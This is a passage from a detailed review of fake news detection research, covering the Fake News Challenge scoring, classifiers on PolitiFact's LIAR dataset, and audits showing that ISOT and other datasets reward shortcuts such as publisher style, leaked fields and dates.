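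or 84% of the maximum, without distinguishing any stances. If it also learned to recognise all 20 disagreements, it would gain only 15 points, about 3% of the maximum.

### The winners and the re-analysis

Fifty teams took part, and a group from Talos, Cisco's security research arm, won. Baird, Sibley and Pan describe their entry as a plain average of two models. One was a convolutional neural network, which scans a text for informative short runs of words. The other used gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees used simple features, such as how many words the headline and the article share and how similar their TF-IDF values are.

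The runners-up used features no more elaborate than the winner's. Athene, a team from the Technical University of Darmstadt, combined the votes of five neural networks that used word counts and topic models. A team from University College London used one small network with counts of the 5,000 most frequent words and one TF-IDF similarity score.

Hanselowski and colleagues reran all three systems and reproduced the published scores. They then calculated F1 for each class and averaged the four values, so that "disagree" counted as much as "unrelated". They also had five people label 200 pairs to see how well humans do the task.

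| | Challenge score | Average F1 | F1 on "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos (winner) | 0.820 | 0.582 | 0.035 |
| Athene | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.151 |
| University College London | 0.817 | 0.583 | 0.114 |
| Always "discuss" if related | 0.833 | 0.444 | 0 |
| Human raters | 0.859 | 0.754 | 0.667 |

A program that perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs and labelled every related pair "discuss" would have won. The real systems came close to that separation, with an F1 of about 0.99 on "unrelated". Talos's decision trees alone scored 0.830, better than the winning combination, but they almost never predicted "disagree", and the neural network never predicted "discuss".

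Some of the researchers behind the re-analysis had also built Athene, which ranks first of the three systems under their preferred measure. This is a possible conflict of interest, but averaging F1 over the classes is a standard method, and the weakness of the original scoring rule can be shown by arithmetic.

The low scores on "disagree" are a serious problem because a fact-checker looking into a dubious claim needs the articles that dispute it. The scheme for labelling the Danish visa claim false also depends on finding such articles. The systems relied heavily on shared vocabulary and cue words. They treated "said" or "allegedly" as signs of "discuss", but had only a few words, such as "hoax", to indicate disagreement. They had trouble with sentences like "If the bizarre story about... sounded outlandish, that's because it was", which contains no such word. A new model from Hanselowski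 and colleagues, which also processed the words in order, raised F1 on "disagree" to only 0.180.

A shortage of "disagree" examples was part of the cause. Hanselowski and colleagues built a second dataset from reader debates at the *New York Times*, in which 10% of the pairs were disagreements, compared with 2% in the Challenge data. When they trained the Talos system on these debates, its F1 on "disagree" rose to 0.598, but the score was zero when they trained it on the Challenge data and tested it on the debates.

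### Is a yes-or-no label the wrong one?

The Challenge's organisers gave up the true-or-false label because they thought machines could not assign it. Bodrunova objects to the label itself, arguing from a review of 45 conceptual works on fake news that computational researchers have reduced a wide range of distortions, from bias to satire, to a yes-or-no question. UN and EU policy distinguishes intentional falsehood, which governments should counter, from distorted or slanted reporting, which they should tolerate because suppressing it would do more harm to free speech. A binary label cannot record that distinction. Bodrunova proposes five dimensions instead, including whether a text states facts or interprets them and whether a human or an AI wrote it.

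The narrow definition arguably already answers this criticism. The claim that the Pope endorsed Trump is either true or false, and a slanted article about the Pope falls outside the definition. A platform can also use a classifier's score, instead of its yes-or-no label, to decide what a human should check first. Bodrunova concedes that computational methods are better at detection, and that media scholars have not supplied clear textual markers for the categories they want to distinguish.

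This reply is unconvincing because many datasets do not follow the definition. Just over half of the articles from the list of fake news sites that Allcott and Gentzkow used appeared to be false, so labelling articles by publisher would wrongly mark nearly half of them as fake. A classifier with more output classes would have the same problem if its labels still applied to publishers rather than individual articles.

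Finer categories are also harder to label consistently. The Challenge's five human raters agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.686 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement), but among the three related stances it was only 0.218. If people cannot reliably tell "discuss" from "disagree", they may well have trouble with Bodrunova's line between fact and interpretation, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn their inconsistencies. People can at least agree on a binary label for clearly false stories when the doubtful ones are left out, but leaving them out makes the test easier than the real task, because a platform has to handle those stories too.

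### Money and the agenda up to 2026

After the election, foundations and technology companies paid for some of the new work, usually in small amounts. Google gave a total of €150,000 to the fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Factmata and to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative site. In June 2017, Poynter (2017) listed 20 projects eligible for $50,000 each, many of which aimed to educate readers rather than detect fake news. Popular Science reported $1.2 million in funding for a fact-checking project at Duke University, including $200,000 from Facebook.

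Public funding for this research became politically contested in the United States. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research in computer science, began cancelling grants on misinformation and disinformation. The agency said it would not support work on combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. Papers often appear a year or more after the grants that fund them, so publication counts up to 2025 would hardly show the effect.

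The effect may also differ between disciplines. Authors in the United States contributed to 38% of the articles in *Mapping Fake News Research in Digital Media*, far more than those in any other country. China, the United States and India each produce a large share of the transformer research that Ab Rahman and colleagues counted. Most of that research is still about text on social media, but the newer topics are posts that combine text with images, and generative AI, both as a detection tool and as a source of false content.

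## LIAR: judging short political claims from their wording

The organisers of the Fake News Challenge abandoned true-or-false verdicts partly because they had too little labelled data. A few months later, *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short political statements with PolitiFact's verdicts. Earlier datasets of this kind had 221 and 300 claims. LIAR became a standard test of whether a classifier can judge a claim from its wording, and scores on it have stayed low.

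### The statements and their grades

The statements average 18 words and date mostly from 2007 to 2016. Politicians made many of them in speeches, interviews and debates, and others come from Facebook posts. PolitiFact's editors graded each one "true", "mostly true", "half true", "barely true", "false" or "pants on fire". There are 1,050 "pants on fire" statements and between 2,063 and 2,638 for each of the other grades.

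Each entry also lists the claim's subject and context, and the speaker's name, job, home state, party and past record. In one entry, Donald Trump claims in a "presidential announcement speech" that growth in gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact graded the claim "pants on fire" because growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years.

Wang read PolitiFact's reports on a random sample of statements and mostly agreed with its verdicts (kappa 0.82). This is weaker evidence than independent grading, because Wang had seen PolitiFact's reasoning first. PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed position, and Wang converted those ratings from "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip" to "false", "half true" and "true". But a politician can change position without saying anything false. These items are probably few. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for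 Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found only 298 of them among the 25,224 PolitiFact items they collected.

### The hybrid network

Wang trained several classifiers on 10,269 statements, tuned them on 1,284 and tested them on 1,283. The most elaborate was a hybrid convolutional network, which combines the text with the other fields:

1. It turns each word into a list of 300 numbers. These come from word2vec, a program that had already processed a large body of Google News text and gives similar numbers to words used in similar ways.
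2. Small filters slide along the statement, and each gives a high value where a short run of words fits its pattern. The network keeps only the highest value from each filter.
3. Each value in the other fields, such as a party or a speaker's name, gets its own list of numbers, which starts out random and changes during training. These lists pass through another set of filters and then through an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step, here in both directions.
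4. The network joins the two results and computes a score $z_k$ for each of the six grades. It turns the scores into probabilities and chooses the grade with the highest one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6} e^{z_j}}$$

| Accuracy | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Most common grade every time | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Text only | 26.0% | 27.0% |
| Text and speaker's name | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Text and past record | 24.6% | 24.1% |
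| Text and all fields | 24.7% | 27.4% |

The full network graded about 352 test statements correctly, compared with 267 for a program that always answers "half true". Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because grading a true statement "mostly true" counts as just as wrong as grading it "pants on fire".

Wang concluded that the extra fields bring a significant improvement, but the evidence is weak. With all the extra fields, the network classified about five more test statements correctly than it did with text alone, a difference well within the sampling error of a test this size. On the validation data, adding all the fields lowered its accuracy. Anyone choosing a model by its validation score would have picked text plus the speaker's name, which got 24.8% on the test.

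### The speaker's past record

The past record is a list of how often PolitiFact has given the speaker each grade except "true". Mitt Romney's record has 19 statements rated "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true".

According to Wang, these counts include the statement that the classifier is supposed to judge, so researchers have to subtract it first, or the answer leaks into the input. If PolitiFact has checked a speaker only once, a 1 under "false" reveals that the statement is false, and a row of zeros reveals that it is true, because "true" is the only grade without a count. For Romney, who has 176 counted statements, one extra makes almost no difference, so the leak is worst for people whom PolitiFact rarely checks. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) describes the counts as covering only the training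 set, which would confine the leak to the training statements.

In Wang's test, including the speaker's record of past PolitiFact ratings lowered accuracy. Pelrine and colleagues left the record out of their experiments, although they report that researchers after Wang found it helped considerably while most of the other fields did not. A model that uses the record learns how PolitiFact has graded a person before. PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random, so a politician can have a poor record from a few controversial claims and still say many true things that nobody checks. The model would then be too likely to label that politician's ordinary statements false. It would also have no record to use for a newly created account.

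Changing the gender in a speaker's job title can change a language model's verdict. In *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) gave six models 8,243 LIAR statements, each with a neutral, a male and a female version of the speaker's title. Depending on the model, the verdict differed between versions for 9.8% to 35.1% of statements. GPT-4.1 Mini rated "For the past year, I was censored and muzzled" false from a "U.S. Representative" but true from a "Female U.S. Representative". Some of the changes may be due to chance, because the models ran on their default settings, which usually add some randomness. Consistent bias for or against one gender was small.

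### The 2025 re-test

In *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (December 2025), Hasan, Roy and Nafis examined how well a classifier can judge claims from their wording alone. They kept Wang's split, dropped all fields except the claim's text and tested nine standard algorithms. Each algorithm received the text as plain word counts, TF-IDF values or GloVe vectors, which are ready-made lists of numbers for words, much like word2vec's. For the two-class version, they counted "half true" and above as real and the rest as fake.

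For each algorithm, the table shows the version with the highest weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each grade and gives more weight to common grades.

| Algorithm | Six grades: training accuracy | Six grades: test accuracy | Six grades: weighted F1 | Two classes: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.236 | 0.230 | 0.323 | 0.591 |
| Support vector machine | 0.805 | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.624 |
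| Extra Trees | 0.998 | 0.257 | 0.314 | 0.607 |
| Random forest | 0.952 | 0.257 | 0.275 | 0.613 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.235 | 0.220 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Decision tree | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.268 | 0.579 |
| XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 0.799 | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.607 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.239 | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.596 |

Hasan and colleagues describe 0.32 as a "performance ceiling" for sorting claims into six grades. With two classes, the most accurate model was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Using plain word counts, it reached 0.624, close to a published 0.620 for RoBERTa. They concluded that the text contains too little information about truth and that model size is not the main obstacle.

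The 0.32 figure is odd because AdaBoost, which combines many very simple rules, has the highest F1 but one of the lowest accuracies. For a classifier this close to guessing, weighted F1 is normally no higher than accuracy. One possible cause is that the calculation weighted each grade by how often the classifier predicted it, not by how often it occurred. With that weighting, answering "half true" every time would score 0.34 and exceed the ceiling. The accuracies are safer to use, and the highest in any configuration was 0.262, slightly below the 0.270 of Wang's text-only network.

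### Weak models, noisy grades or too little data

The tie with RoBERTa comes from comparing two different experiments. The 0.620 is from *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2019), which used its own random split, deleted common words and cut the endings off the rest. This preparation suits RoBERTa poorly because the model learned from whole sentences. Pelrine and colleagues used nearly the same test set as the re-test and got 64.7% from RoBERTa and 66.7% from ConvBERT, a variant of BERT. ConvBERT's four-point lead over the support vector machine is substantial, given that a program that always answers "real" would get about 56%.

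Stronger models also did better on the six-grade task. DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, reached 29.9% in tests by Pelrine and colleagues. The best text-only result listed in *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models* (2022) is 34.5%. The limit found in the re-test therefore applies to its nine algorithms, and somewhat better results are possible from the text alone.

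Better models have not solved the problem. GPT-4 reached 68.2% on two classes, and some of that may come from facts learned in training rather than from the wording. DeVerna and colleagues gave newer language models PolitiFact claims and the speakers' names. On six grades, the standard models without web search had an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged equally over the grades.

Noisy grades are another possible explanation, although the grades are not mostly noise. About 38% of LIAR's test statements are "barely true" or "half true", the grades on either side of the two-class cut, and an editor could easily have put some of them on the other side. But Pelrine and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model got better at the two-class task when they trained it on all six grades. They also tested GPT-4 on a newer set of claims, giving it PolitiFact's articles with the final verdict removed,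 and its two-class F1 was about 0.91. The labels mostly follow from the evidence in the articles, although an article's tone may also reveal the verdict.

The re-test provides the least evidence about the effect of the amount of data. Hasan and colleagues tried SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rarer grades by blending existing ones, and the best F1 fell slightly, from 0.323 to 0.312. This suggests that uneven class sizes are not the main problem. But blended examples contain no new statements, so the experiment can't show whether ten times as many real ones would improve the results.

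The drop from 99.9% accuracy in training to 24.9% in testing does not settle the question either, because large collections of decision trees can memorise almost any labels, even random ones, and such overfitting is also common when data is scarce. Hasan and colleagues suspect that the models memorised names and slogans, but acknowledge that they did not inspect the models to check. Memorising sometimes even helps on LIAR. For example, one test statement says that "we" have doubled the production of clean energy, and a training statement says nearly the same about the use of renewable energy.

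More data might well help a classifier learn more about how false political claims tend to be worded, but it would not help with claims whose truth depends on facts missing from the sentence.

### A claim about 60,000 jobs

The speaker of statement 6263 in LIAR compares employment with 2008 and claims "60,000 fewer jobs today in this state". To check the claim, a fact-checker has to:

1. Find out which state the speaker means.
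2. Find out when the speaker said it, since "today" could be any date over several years.
3. Choose a figure for 2008, when employment fell during the year, so that January and December give different answers.
4. Look up the number of jobs on the date of the statement and subtract.

Suppose the state had 2.50 million jobs in 2008 and 2.44 million when the speaker made the claim. The claim is exactly right. If employment recovers to 2.48 million by the next year, the same sentence overstates the loss by a factor of three. A classifier that has only the text must give the sentence the same score in both years. It can at best learn how PolitiFact usually grades similar sentences.

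LIAR's other fields only partly solve this. The home state probably answers the first question, but the fields listed in *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) don't include a date.

GPT-4 declined to rate this statement and 68 others in the test set, and one of the researchers confirmed by hand that none of them could be judged without more context. More than 20 are only topics, such as "On redistricting". These probably come from PolitiFact's scale for changes of position, where the label rates whether a politician's position on the issue has changed and the text contains no claim.

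### LIAR-New

Pelrine and colleagues then built LIAR-New, which has 1,957 PolitiFact statements from late September 2021 to November 2022, in English and French. They chose these dates because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it was unlikely to have seen the verdicts. Three people labelled each statement by whether anyone could judge it without further context:

- Possible (927 statements): the claim is clear, or the missing context hardly matters.
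- Hard (581): important context is missing, but a judgement may still be possible.
- Impossible (449): nobody can recover the missing context, or the statement makes no claim.

These categories are hard to apply too. All three people chose the same label for only 363 statements. In an earlier round with just two categories, 1,063 statements were labelled impossible to decide. The share of undecidable claims therefore depends heavily on the definition, though Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, found the problem in most of the claim datasets they checked.

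About 85% of the statements have one of the three lowest grades, so a program that always answers "false" would beat GPT-4's accuracy of 81.2%. F1 averaged over the two classes is more informative, because that program would score only about 46 on it.

| Average F1 | Possible | Hard | Impossible | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, must answer | 73.7 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4, may decline (answered statements only) | 75.1 | 78.4 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
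| RoBERTa, trained on LIAR's six grades | 57.3 | 60.9 | 71.5 | 64.0 |

GPT-4 did worse the more context a statement lacked, as one would expect of a model that uses knowledge about the world. But RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody could judge. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned shortcuts, meaning patterns in PolitiFact's data that happen to correlate with the labels.

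Letting GPT-4 decline to judge statements raised its overall F1 by eight points. It declined 906 statements, of which 306 were impossible, 352 hard and 248 possible. On the original LIAR test set it declined nearly three quarters of the statements and was right on 82% of the rest. A fact-checking team could use such a program to check the easier claims, but would still have to check most claims itself.

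Supplying context had a larger effect. On LIAR-New, the F1 was about 0.91 with PolitiFact's articles, and an August 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.99 when the articles also included the verdict. An article supplies the speaker, the date and the evidence together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also exists only after PolitiFact has checked the claim. Programs that search the web for evidence have done well on LIAR, with an F1 of 0.87 on real claims and 0.83 on fake ones in *Verify as You Go* (2026), but for claims this old a search can also find PolitiFact's verdict.

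## The ISOT corpus and 74 other datasets: what near-perfect scores measure

Scores on LIAR have stayed low, but researchers often report near-perfect scores on other datasets. *测试中AI系统判断真假新闻准确率较高* (刘, 2026), an October report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, described a detector from India that was right more than 98% of the time on two datasets. Its developers, Jonnala and Devi, combined a transformer with a "deer-hunting" algorithm, which looks for good model settings by imitating how hunters track prey. They plan to test it next on real social media posts.

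Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026), the press release from the paper's publisher, equates this accuracy with "missing just one or two fake news items in every 100". This is wrong because false alarms also count as errors. If a detector made two errors in a test of 50 fake and 50 real articles, it could have missed two fakes, which is 4% of them, or it could have missed none and raised two false alarms. If only 1% of posts were fake, and a detector classified 98% of both fake and real posts correctly, two thirds of the posts it flagged would be real.

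The two datasets probably matter more than the algorithm, but neither the press release nor the newspaper report names them. In *Integrating Metaheuristics and Two-Tiered Classification for Enhanced Fake News Detection*, Narang, Singh and Monga reported 98% for a similar detector, which they tuned with algorithms modelled on red deer and African vultures. Part of their data came from the ISOT corpus, on which a linear model using TF-IDF values reaches 99% after less than 15 seconds of training on an ordinary processor.

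### One real publisher

ISOT consists of 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters, all labelled real, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged, all labelled fake. Most of the articles cover US politics in 2016 and 2017. Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, hosts a widely used copy called "Fake and Real News". Ahmed and colleagues, who introduced the corpus, already reported accuracies in the high nineties using linear models trained on short runs of words.

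ISOT's labels are an extreme case of labeling by publisher, since a single publisher supplies the whole real class. Some articles in the fake class are probably accurate. If only about half of that class were false, as with the fake news sites on Allcott and Gentzkow's list, a perfect judge of truth would agree with only about three quarters of the labels. A classifier that agrees with 99% of them would have to be using something other than truth.

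Verma, who audited the corpus in 2026, describes this as a problem that no model can solve. ISOT has no false Reuters stories and no outlet with articles in both classes, so a classifier that only recognises Reuters articles can match the labels at least as well as one that detects false claims. Models learn whichever pattern is easier, and house style is much easier to learn than fact-checking.

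### Three leaks

Verma first looked for leaks, meaning information that gives away the label but is unrelated to what the article reports. Verma used logistic regression on TF-IDF values for every test in this part of the audit, so that only the data changed.

The worst leak is a field called "subject", which has these values:

| Label | Subjects and number of articles |
|---|---|
| Real | politicsNews (11,272), worldnews (10,145) |
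| Fake | News (9,050), politics (6,841), left-news (4,459), Government News (1,570), US_News (783), Middle-east (778) |

No value in the subject field occurs in both the real and the fake articles. A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000. If researchers leave the field in their data, their score doesn't measure how well the classifier can judge an article from its text.

The tag "(Reuters)" is another leak. Reuters stories usually open with a city and this tag, which appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A one-line program that labeled an article real whenever it contained the tag would be right on about 99.6% of the corpus. It would also label the false story about the Pope endorsing Trump as real if someone added the tag.

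The corpus has 6,251 duplicate texts, 6,026 of them in the fake class. When Verma split the articles at random without removing the duplicates, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) appeared word for word in the training set. The true overlap is larger because Verma counted only exact copies, not lightly edited ones.

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and text | 0.9935 |
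| Title and text, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and text, Reuters' name removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and text, both removed | 0.9814 |

Removing the duplicates and the agency's name together lowered F1 by only 1.21 points in a classifier that already lacked the subject field, leaving it 1.86 points below the perfect score. The classifier could have memorised a fifth of the test articles, but it did almost as well on new ones, so removing the copies barely changed the score. Verma therefore exaggerates the damage in writing that about a fifth of the uncleaned test score reflects memorised text.

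Verma also ran the cleaned data with randomly shuffled labels to check that the program was not leaking the answers. The AUC was 0.497, about what guessing would give.

### What the classifier uses after the cleaning

An F1 of 0.98 is still far too high for a program that cannot check facts. Verma tried three ways to find out where the score came from.

The first was to change how the program represented the text. Verma varied the vocabulary from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, counted single words, pairs or triples, and kept or dropped common words. F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984 and was highest with the smallest vocabulary. Using headlines alone still gave an F1 of 0.927.

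Verma then reduced the training data. The F1 was 0.680 with 135 articles and 0.933 with 543, which is 2% of the training set, so the difference between the two classes is easy to learn from few examples.

In the most informative test, Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights in the classifier, removed the highest-ranked ones from the vocabulary along with every word pair containing them, and trained the classifier again. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000.

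The deleted words reflect the sources' writing style and page format, not whether the articles are true. "Said", the days of the week and "factbox" pointed to real articles because Reuters attributes statements, dates events by weekday and labels background summaries "factbox". "Video", "watch", "featured image" and "Getty Images" pointed to fake ones because they come from web pages with embedded media and photo credits.

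Verma still had a good classifier after deleting 1,000 such words, so filtering out suspicious terms cannot fix the corpus. Verma attributes the remaining signal to editorial style. Some of it may be subject matter, since the two classes cover different topics and word counts do not separate topic from style. Neither style nor subject matter would help a classifier decide whether a particular Reuters story was correct.

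Invented stories may also read differently from true ones, as the hypothesis from forensic psychology predicts. ISOT cannot test this because any such difference would be mixed up with the difference between Reuters and the other sources.

### New topics: base rate, threshold and real loss

Verma then compared the random split with a test on new topics. The classifier trained on Reuters' US political coverage and on fake articles filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news". The test set contained Reuters' world news and the fake articles from the three remaining subjects.

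The model with the best validation score was a passive-aggressive classifier, a linear model that goes through the training articles one at a time. It changes its weights only when it misclassifies an article or classifies it correctly by too small a margin, and it makes the smallest change that corrects the problem. On the random split, it labeled 24 real articles as fake and missed 44 fakes among 7,766 articles, for an F1 of 0.9905. On the new topics, it still caught 95% of the fakes, but its precision fell from 0.993 to 0.701 and its F1 fell to 0.8067.

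Part of this drop comes from the smaller share of fake articles in the test set. The three remaining fake subjects are small, so only 11.9% of the test articles were fake, compared with 46.1% in the random split. To correct for this, Verma discarded real test articles at random until 46.1% were fake, and got an average F1 of 0.9427 over 20 repetitions. Verma concluded that most of the 18-point drop came from the base rate and a badly placed threshold.

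The base rate did little damage by itself, though. From Verma's figures, the share of real articles that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from about 0.6% on the random split to about 5.5% on new topics. If it had kept the error rates of the random split and only the base rate had changed, its precision would have been

$$\frac{0.119 \times 0.9877}{0.119 \times 0.9877 + 0.881 \times 0.0057} \approx 0.96,$$

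and its F1 about 0.97. This gives all four combinations:

| F1 | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates of the random split | 0.991 | 0.97 (calculated) |
| Error rates on new topics | 0.943 | 0.807 |

The lower base rate alone lowers the score by about two points, and the extra errors alone lower it by about five. Together they lower it by 18, because nearly all the extra errors are false alarms and the test has more than seven real articles for every fake. Real platforms have an even lower base rate, so a rise in false alarms would reduce precision even more there.

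A higher threshold would have prevented some of the false alarms. With the best possible threshold, F1 on the new topics would have been 0.889. But finding that threshold would require labelled articles about the new topics, which a team using the classifier would usually not have.

Verma used average precision to measure the loss that changing the threshold cannot repair. To calculate it, one ranks the test articles from most to least suspicious, finds the share of fakes among the articles up to and including each fake one, and averages these shares. Average precision fell from 0.9995 on the random split to 0.9475 on the new topics, which Verma counts as the real loss.

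This figure is a little too pessimistic because average precision depends on the base rate, although Verma describes it as immune. A random ordering gets an average precision equal to the share of fakes. The AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872. Errors still rose substantially, with the classifier rating a real article more suspicious than a fake one in about 1 of every 2,000 pairs on the random split and about 1 of every 80 on the new topics.

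Even in this test, classifiers could still use the main shortcut, Reuters' house style, because Reuters wrote all the real articles in both the training and the test data. Splitting the data by publisher would make a harder test, but the Kaggle copy does not list the outlets behind the fake articles, and the real articles have only one publisher.

Verma also trained the classifier on earlier articles and tested it on later ones. The share of fakes was again low, at 11.3%, but F1 was 0.977. With the base rate restored, it was 0.991, the same as on the random split. Splitting by date, which researchers often recommend as a more realistic test, makes almost no difference on ISOT because the publishers did not change their style much between 2016 and 2017.

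### A stronger model does worse

Perhaps a linear model relies on style because it cannot represent anything better. Verma tested this by fine-tuning DistilBERT, which can use context and word order, on the same articles with the same splits.

| Model and test | F1 | F1 with 46.1% fake | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random split | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Linear, new topics | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
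| Linear, later dates | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| DistilBERT, random split | 0.9993 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DistilBERT, new topics | 0.2592 | 0.6886 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
| DistilBERT, later dates | 0.9922 | 0.9985 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

DistilBERT was almost perfect on the random split. On the new topics, it caught nearly every fake because it flagged almost everything, including about 77% of Reuters' world news. It still rated most fakes as more likely to be fake than most real articles, but even the best possible threshold would have raised its F1 only to 0.80, lower than the linear model's F1 at its original threshold.

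Verma repeated the experiment with five seeds. Average precision on the new topics had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. The best run reached 0.923, still below the linear model's score.

The validation scores did not predict the poor test results, because Verma took the validation articles from the same subjects as the training articles, as anyone without labelled data on the new topics would have to do. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, higher than on the random split, but its test F1 in the same run was 0.26. A developer choosing between the two models by validation score would have chosen DistilBERT.

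Verma concludes that the stronger model's capacity let it learn the shortcut more precisely, a mechanism Schuster and colleagues had described for machine-written text. The experiment does not fully establish this because the two models received different text. Verma removed punctuation, capitals and digits from the linear model's input but kept punctuation and digits in DistilBERT's. Verma argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation and number formats are also part of a publisher's house style, so they may have given it more shortcuts to learn. Verma also tried only one such model, with two passes through the training data and no tuning, so a different model or training setup might hold up better.

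### From ISOT to LIAR

For the last test, Verma trained the models on the whole cleaned corpus and applied them to 1,267 statements from LIAR's test set, after reducing the six grades to two classes. The AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than a program that always answers "real", which would be right 56.4% of the time.

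Verma calls this the decisive test, but LIAR and ISOT differ in more than their publishers. LIAR's statements have no headlines or photo credits and average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415. Verma checked that every statement contained at least one term from ISOT's vocabulary, but one term gives a classifier little information.

LIAR is also hard for models trained on it. The best two-class results from wording alone are around 65%, so even a classifier that had learned everything useful in the claims' wording would not score far above chance. The near-zero transfer still shows that a 99% score on ISOT does not reflect a general ability to recognise false claims. It does not show how the same models would do on articles from other publishers, which an ISOT classifier would have to handle in practice. Verma suggests NELA-GT for testing that.

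### Checking 75 datasets for shortcuts

ISOT might be an unusually bad dataset. Thibault and colleagues looked more broadly, collecting 75 misinformation datasets with a total of about 121 million items and converting the labels to a common scheme of true, false, mixed and unknown. They then examined the quality of 36 datasets of claims, which are one or two sentences long, and nine datasets of longer texts, including ISOT. They couldn't run every check on every dataset, because some contain only tweet IDs and many have no dates.

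To find shortcuts in the vocabulary, Thibault and colleagues took the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, leaving out very common ones such as "the". They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, on those words alone. They flagged the dataset if the forest did much better than random guesses made in proportion to the size of each class, since 40 frequent words should not be enough to tell true from false.

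They flagged six claim datasets: CoAID, IFND, MM-COVID, TruthSeeker2023, Twitter15 and Twitter16. They also flagged six of the eight datasets of longer texts that they could test, including ISOT.

In the TruthSeeker2023 dataset, nearly all tweets that mention a politician are labelled false, and the labels vary much only for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets containing "vaccines", "pfizer" or "michigan" are consistently labelled false, while those containing "marijuana", "wealth" or "terrorism" are always labelled true. A classifier trained on these tweets would probably flag an accurate post about vaccines because of its topic.

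This check can catch only crude shortcuts. Verma's classifier still had an F1 of 0.926 without its 1,000 strongest words, so a dataset could pass a 40-word test even if its classes differ strongly in style. A pass means that one kind of shortcut is absent or weak.

Thibault and colleagues checked for dates in the same way, training a random forest on the date of each item or, for tweets, on the first three digits of the ID number, which depend on the time of posting. If researchers collect true and false items in different periods, the date predicts the label, and so does any mention of an event from one of those periods. The problem was extreme in Twitter15 and Twitter16, severe in ISOT and two other datasets of longer texts, BanFakeNews and TI-CNN, and milder in two claim datasets, MediaEval and Rumors.

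Dates predict ISOT's labels, because 2,926 of the fake articles fall outside the period that the Reuters articles cover, and fakes are much rarer towards the end of the period that both classes share. This is consistent with Verma's finding that a split by date makes little difference, since a classifier that relies on Reuters' style does not need the dates and works equally well on later articles. A dataset can therefore have a severe date leak even if classifiers pass a test on later data.

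### Claims that nobody can judge

The third check was whether each dataset gives enough information to tell if an item is true or false. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator is meant. Pelrine and colleagues had found many such claims in LIAR, and Thibault and colleagues wanted to know how common they were in other datasets.

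Eight experts labelled 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each, and at least two of them labelled most of the claims. They chose between three categories:

- Feasible: the text gives enough context to settle whether the claim is true.
- Feasible with web search: some key information is missing, but a search could supply it.
- Not feasible: the text is so vague or incomplete that a search would not help.

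A language model did the same for a larger sample of 300 items per dataset, or 8,700 claims and 2,700 longer texts in total. Its judgments were usually slightly more lenient than the experts'.

All nine annotators (the eight people and the model) put at least half of the claims outside the "feasible" category. A classifier that uses only the wording has no valid way to judge those claims, so if it gets them right more often than chance, it is probably using a shortcut. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparing such classifiers may identify the best shortcut learner instead of the best detector.

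Programs that can search the web have a better chance, but most claim datasets are poor tests for them too. Thibault and colleagues passed a dataset if at least 75% of its items were feasible with search, and most of the claim datasets failed even this generous standard.

With about 42 claims per dataset, an estimate near 75% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the verdict on a borderline dataset could easily be wrong. The experts' overall result is more reliable because it uses all 1,230 claims, and the model's larger samples led to similar conclusions.

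Longer texts did better because they contain more context. This gives ISOT and LIAR nearly opposite results:

| Dataset | Common words | Dates | Feasible with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| LIAR | Pass | No result | Fail |
| LIAR-New | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| PHEME | Pass | No result | Fail |
| FEVER | Pass | No result | Pass |
| FA-KES | Pass | Pass | Pass |

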